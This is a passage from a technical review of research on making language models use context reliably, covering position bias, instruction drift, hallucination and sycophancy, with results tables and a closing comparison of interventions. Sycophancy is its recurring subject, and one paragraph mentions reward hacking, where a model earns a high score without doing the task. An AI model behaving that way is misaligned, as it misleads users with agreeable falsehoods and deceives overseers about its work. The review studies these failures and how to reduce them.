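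Weston and Sukhbaatar did not vary the position of a fact, and nobody seems to have published a test of the method on current models. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) draws on the idea and compares original, summarised and filtered passages, but the thesis covers hallucination on questions that need several documents, not users' opinions.

### Training away the weak middle

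Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, argue that models learn some of their position bias from the order of documents in their training examples. Search engines put the best matches first, so the documents most easily mistaken for the answer usually come early. A model trained on such lists learns to distrust early documents. For an ideal learner, the probability $r_j$ that document $j$ holds the answer follows

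$$\log r_j = \log \pi(j) + \log\frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is how often the answer was in position $j$ during training, and $c$ is the same for every document. The fraction compares how likely the text $x_j$ would be in that position as an answer document and as a misleading document. If the order is random, neither $\pi(j)$ nor the fraction depends on the position itself, so the ideal learner ignores position.

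The researchers therefore put the answer document in a random position among 20 documents and shuffled the others. They trained the model to repeat the answer it had given when it read only the answer document, so they did not need to supply correct answers. For Vicuna-7B, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the model's accuracy on 735 test questions.

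| Place of the answer document | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| After training | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

Accuracy no longer dips in the middle, but it now climbs towards the end. The small loss in the first position may be real, since a separate set of questions showed a significant loss of 4.4 points there. Accuracy varied less with position when the prompt asked for short answers. Average and worst-position accuracy rose in all six models tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Newer models have less to gain because their accuracy varies less with position.

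One comparison counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, because more attention to the right document did not always improve accuracy. A rival method trained attention heads directly to attend to the answer document. It raised their attention to that document three times as much as Ma and colleagues' method did, but its average accuracy was slightly lower (63.4% against 65.3%). With the answer document in the worst position, its accuracy was 46.7%, below the untrained model's 51.3%.

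Ma and colleagues report no tests of sycophancy or instruction drift. Every training example contained the answer, so the method might make a model less likely to report that an answer is missing.

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) warns that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can improve answers while making them depend less on the evidence supplied. This effect probably does not explain all of Ma and colleagues' gains, because their method also raised accuracy at looking up values in a list from 77.0% to 88.8%, and a model cannot do that task from memory.

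Other training may cause models to neglect context. In an example from *ConvMem* (2026), a question and its source document both named the filmmaker Lev Yilmaz, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning answered "Levni Yilmaz". The dataset's answer key contained the same misspelling, so the agent had probably memorised it.

### Training models to ignore the user

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing a user's opinion as it would if the opinion were removed. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions. One trains the model to write the same words with or without the opinion, and the other trains it to have similar activations. Both reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount without reducing its general knowledge. But the user's opinion was wrong in every test,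 as in Zhao and colleagues' study of image models.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B trained with four consistency methods. Correct suggestions generally lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones, except with one method that barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions in Llama. Only a fifth of the suggestions in the training data were right, so it was reasonable for the models to learn to ignore them. Changing the training targets to reflect whether a suggestion was right mostly weakened the training's effect on both correct and wrong suggestions.

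The benefit of training also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. The researchers had always put it before the question. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the sycophancy. Training with suggestions in several positions helped when the suggestion came at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the start. This matters for the retailer, whose customers always write after the policy.

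Consistency training can also backfire. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), it suppressed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, but amplified sycophancy. The models tested were already sycophantic, and consistency training strengthens whatever a model does most reliably. *Position* (2026) nevertheless proposes consistency objectives for both sycophancy and drift over a conversation, which would at least let researchers compare the two under one method.

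### Rewarding good judgement

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that training against sycophancy often makes models reject users who are right. They instead reward each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer. Other researchers have changed the reward a model receives for following a claim.

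Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained models on prompts that said which answer most people supposedly chose. That majority was right exactly half the time, so following it brought no advantage. Qwen3-4B's accuracy against misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, but some of that gain probably came from general improvement. On the validation questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.8% with no claim in the prompt, but only from 63.3% to 68.7% against a wrong majority. A wrong majority therefore lowered the trained model's accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the original. The training also teaches a model to ignore such claims, which is right only if they carry no information.

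In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded models separately for resisting pressure and for using evidence. For each question, they wrote two passages that supported opposite answers, then added an authority who always backed the same side. To earn a full reward, a model had to change its answer to match the passage, regardless of what the authority said. On an outside test, five models adopted a user's wrong answer 53–64% of the time, down from 69–80%.

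Removing one reward at a time suggested that resisting pressure and following the passage are largely separate skills. Without the reward for resisting pressure, Llama 3.1 8B's answers shifted five times as much under pressure, but its score for following the passage hardly changed. Removing the main reward for following the passage halved that score but weakened resistance to pressure only a little. If neglect of evidence caused sycophancy, the two should have moved together more. But the paper's figures contain errors. Llama 3.1's results after training are identical for factual and opinion questions, and one score is negative although its formula only allows values from 0 to 1.

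Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, show most clearly that a model can learn which contradictions to accept. They gave Qwen2.5-7B clues, stated how reliable each was, let the model choose between two answers, and then had a source contradict it. As in Kumaran and colleagues' test, the model should switch only if the source's reliability is higher than its own confidence. They first tried ordinary training, which rewards a model for resisting bare pressure and for accepting reasoned testimony, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the source is reliable. The table shows how often the model responded correctly as they varied the weight given to accepting testimony.

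| Training | Resisted bare pressure | Accepted a reliable source | Rejected a worthless source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Ordinary, weight 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Ordinary, weight 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Ordinary, weight 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Labels based on reliability | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary training either raised or lowered the model's trust in every source. The last row comes from training in which the preferred response depended on the source's reliability and the model's confidence. After this training, the model also chose correctly 84% of the time across a range of source reliabilities, up from 64%. Training it only to imitate correct responses did not work; the model then chose correctly 50% of the time.

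The model handled reliability given as a percentage, but not as a count such as "3 of 4 cases". It also relied on the reliability stated in the testimony rather than on a separate record of the source's accuracy. A note in the retailer's system prompt that customers often misremember might therefore have little effect on the model's answer to a customer who claims to be certain. The tests used short, artificial prompts and did not cover instruction drift or facts buried in a document.

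### A separate memory for instructions

*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reorganises the conversation before the model reads it. A small model identifies instructions meant to last, such as "keep replies under 200 words", and Rhea puts them at the start of every prompt. It compresses each of the main model's earlier replies into eight vectors. For each new message, it includes the most relevant exchanges in full and moderately relevant ones with the reply compressed, and drops the rest.

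With Mistral 7B, the average score for following instructions rose from 5.8 to 8.2 out of 10, as judged by GPT-4. Answer quality in conversations of more than 60 turns rose from 6.3 to 7.4, while response time increased by 6.5%. Much of the benefit came from compressing or deleting the model's own replies. Compressing them raised the instruction score to 7.4 even without the separate memory, and deleting them while keeping that memory gave 7.9. This fits the idea that a model drifts partly because it imitates its earlier replies.

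Choosing which context to keep can make results worse. Without the separate memory, Rhea's search for relevant exchanges discarded instructions unrelated to the latest question, and the instruction score fell to 2.0. Replacing the history with a running summary cut answer quality in the long conversations from 6.3 to 1.5.

Hong and colleagues did not test sycophancy. Rhea compresses the model's replies but not the user's messages, so it might weaken the assistant's corrections without weakening a customer's repeated claims.

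### Changing attention itself

Two designs change how attention weights are calculated. *Differential Transformer*, by Ye and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), calculates two sets of weights and subtracts a learned share $\lambda$ of the second from the first:

$$\alpha_j = \alpha_j^{(1)} - \lambda\,\alpha_j^{(2)}$$

Suppose clause 9 gets 17% of the attention in the first set and 2% in the second, while the delivery rules get 10% in both. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the clause keeps 15.4% and the delivery rules only 2%. Ye and colleagues report that models with this design find facts in long inputs more reliably and hallucinate less when they summarise documents or answer from them. The design would not cancel out a customer's claim that got high attention only in the first set.

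*Scalable-Softmax*, by Nakanishi (2025), targets dilution. It replaces the constant $e$ in the usual formula with the number of tokens in the context, $n$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{n^{\gamma s_j}}{\sum_i n^{\gamma s_i}}$$

Differences between scores $s_j$ therefore matter more as the context grows. In the earlier example, clause 9's share fell from 17% to 2% when the context grew from 5,000 tokens to 50,000. With this formula, and $\gamma$ set so that the share still starts at 17%, it falls only to about 4%. To stay at 17%, the clause would need a lead of about 8.5 points over the other tokens, instead of the 3 it has. Nakanishi reports better retrieval from long contexts, but the formula gives more weight to whatever already scores highest, including a customer's claim.

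### Every intervention against the four failures

In the table, "mixed" means a method helped in some tests and did harm in others, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far tested it. The row on sycophancy components includes the attention heads that Genadi and colleagues steered. Those heads also attended less to earlier context just before a model's second answer, so neglect may play some part there.

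| Intervention | Instruction drift | Lost in the middle | Contextual hallucination | Factual sycophancy | Harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the relevant text | Helped | Helped | Helped | Untested | Use of stored knowledge |
| Reciting the evidence | Untested | Position untested; helped with length | Untested | Untested | None reported |
| Banning guesses | Untested | Untested | Helped | Untested | One model missed more facts |
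| Prompts against sycophancy | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helped | Acceptance of correct claims |
| Split-softmax and SpotLight | Helped | Untested | Untested | Untested | General accuracy or harmless requests |
| Context Steering, PASTA and INSTABOOST | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Accuracy or relevance in some tests |
| COMPASS | Untested | Untested | Helped | Untested | None reported |
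| Context-aware decoding, CoCoA and ARR | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Some answers that were already correct |
| Resetting memory and context signals | Untested | Untested | Helped | Untested | None reported |
| Subtracting the user's hint | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helped, with images | None reported |
| Steering or removing sycophancy components | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helped | Acceptance of correct claims |
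| System 2 Attention | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helped | Use of correct hints |
| Training on shuffled documents | Untested | Helped | Untested | Untested | Small loss on other long texts in one model |
| Training with earlier conversation (DIAL) | Helped | Untested | Untested | Untested | None reported |
| Consistency training | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Use of correct suggestions |
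| Training with uninformative majorities | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested for users; mixed for majorities | None reported |
| Separate rewards for evidence and resistance | Untested | Untested | Untested; use of evidence rose | Helped | None reported |
| Training on stated reliability | Untested | Untested | Untested; use of reliable sources rose | Helped | Some reluctance to accept good sources |
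| Rhea | Helped | Untested | Untested | Untested | Slightly slower replies |
| Differential Transformer | Untested | Helped | Helped | Untested | None reported |
| Scalable-Softmax | Untested | Helped | Untested | Untested | None reported |
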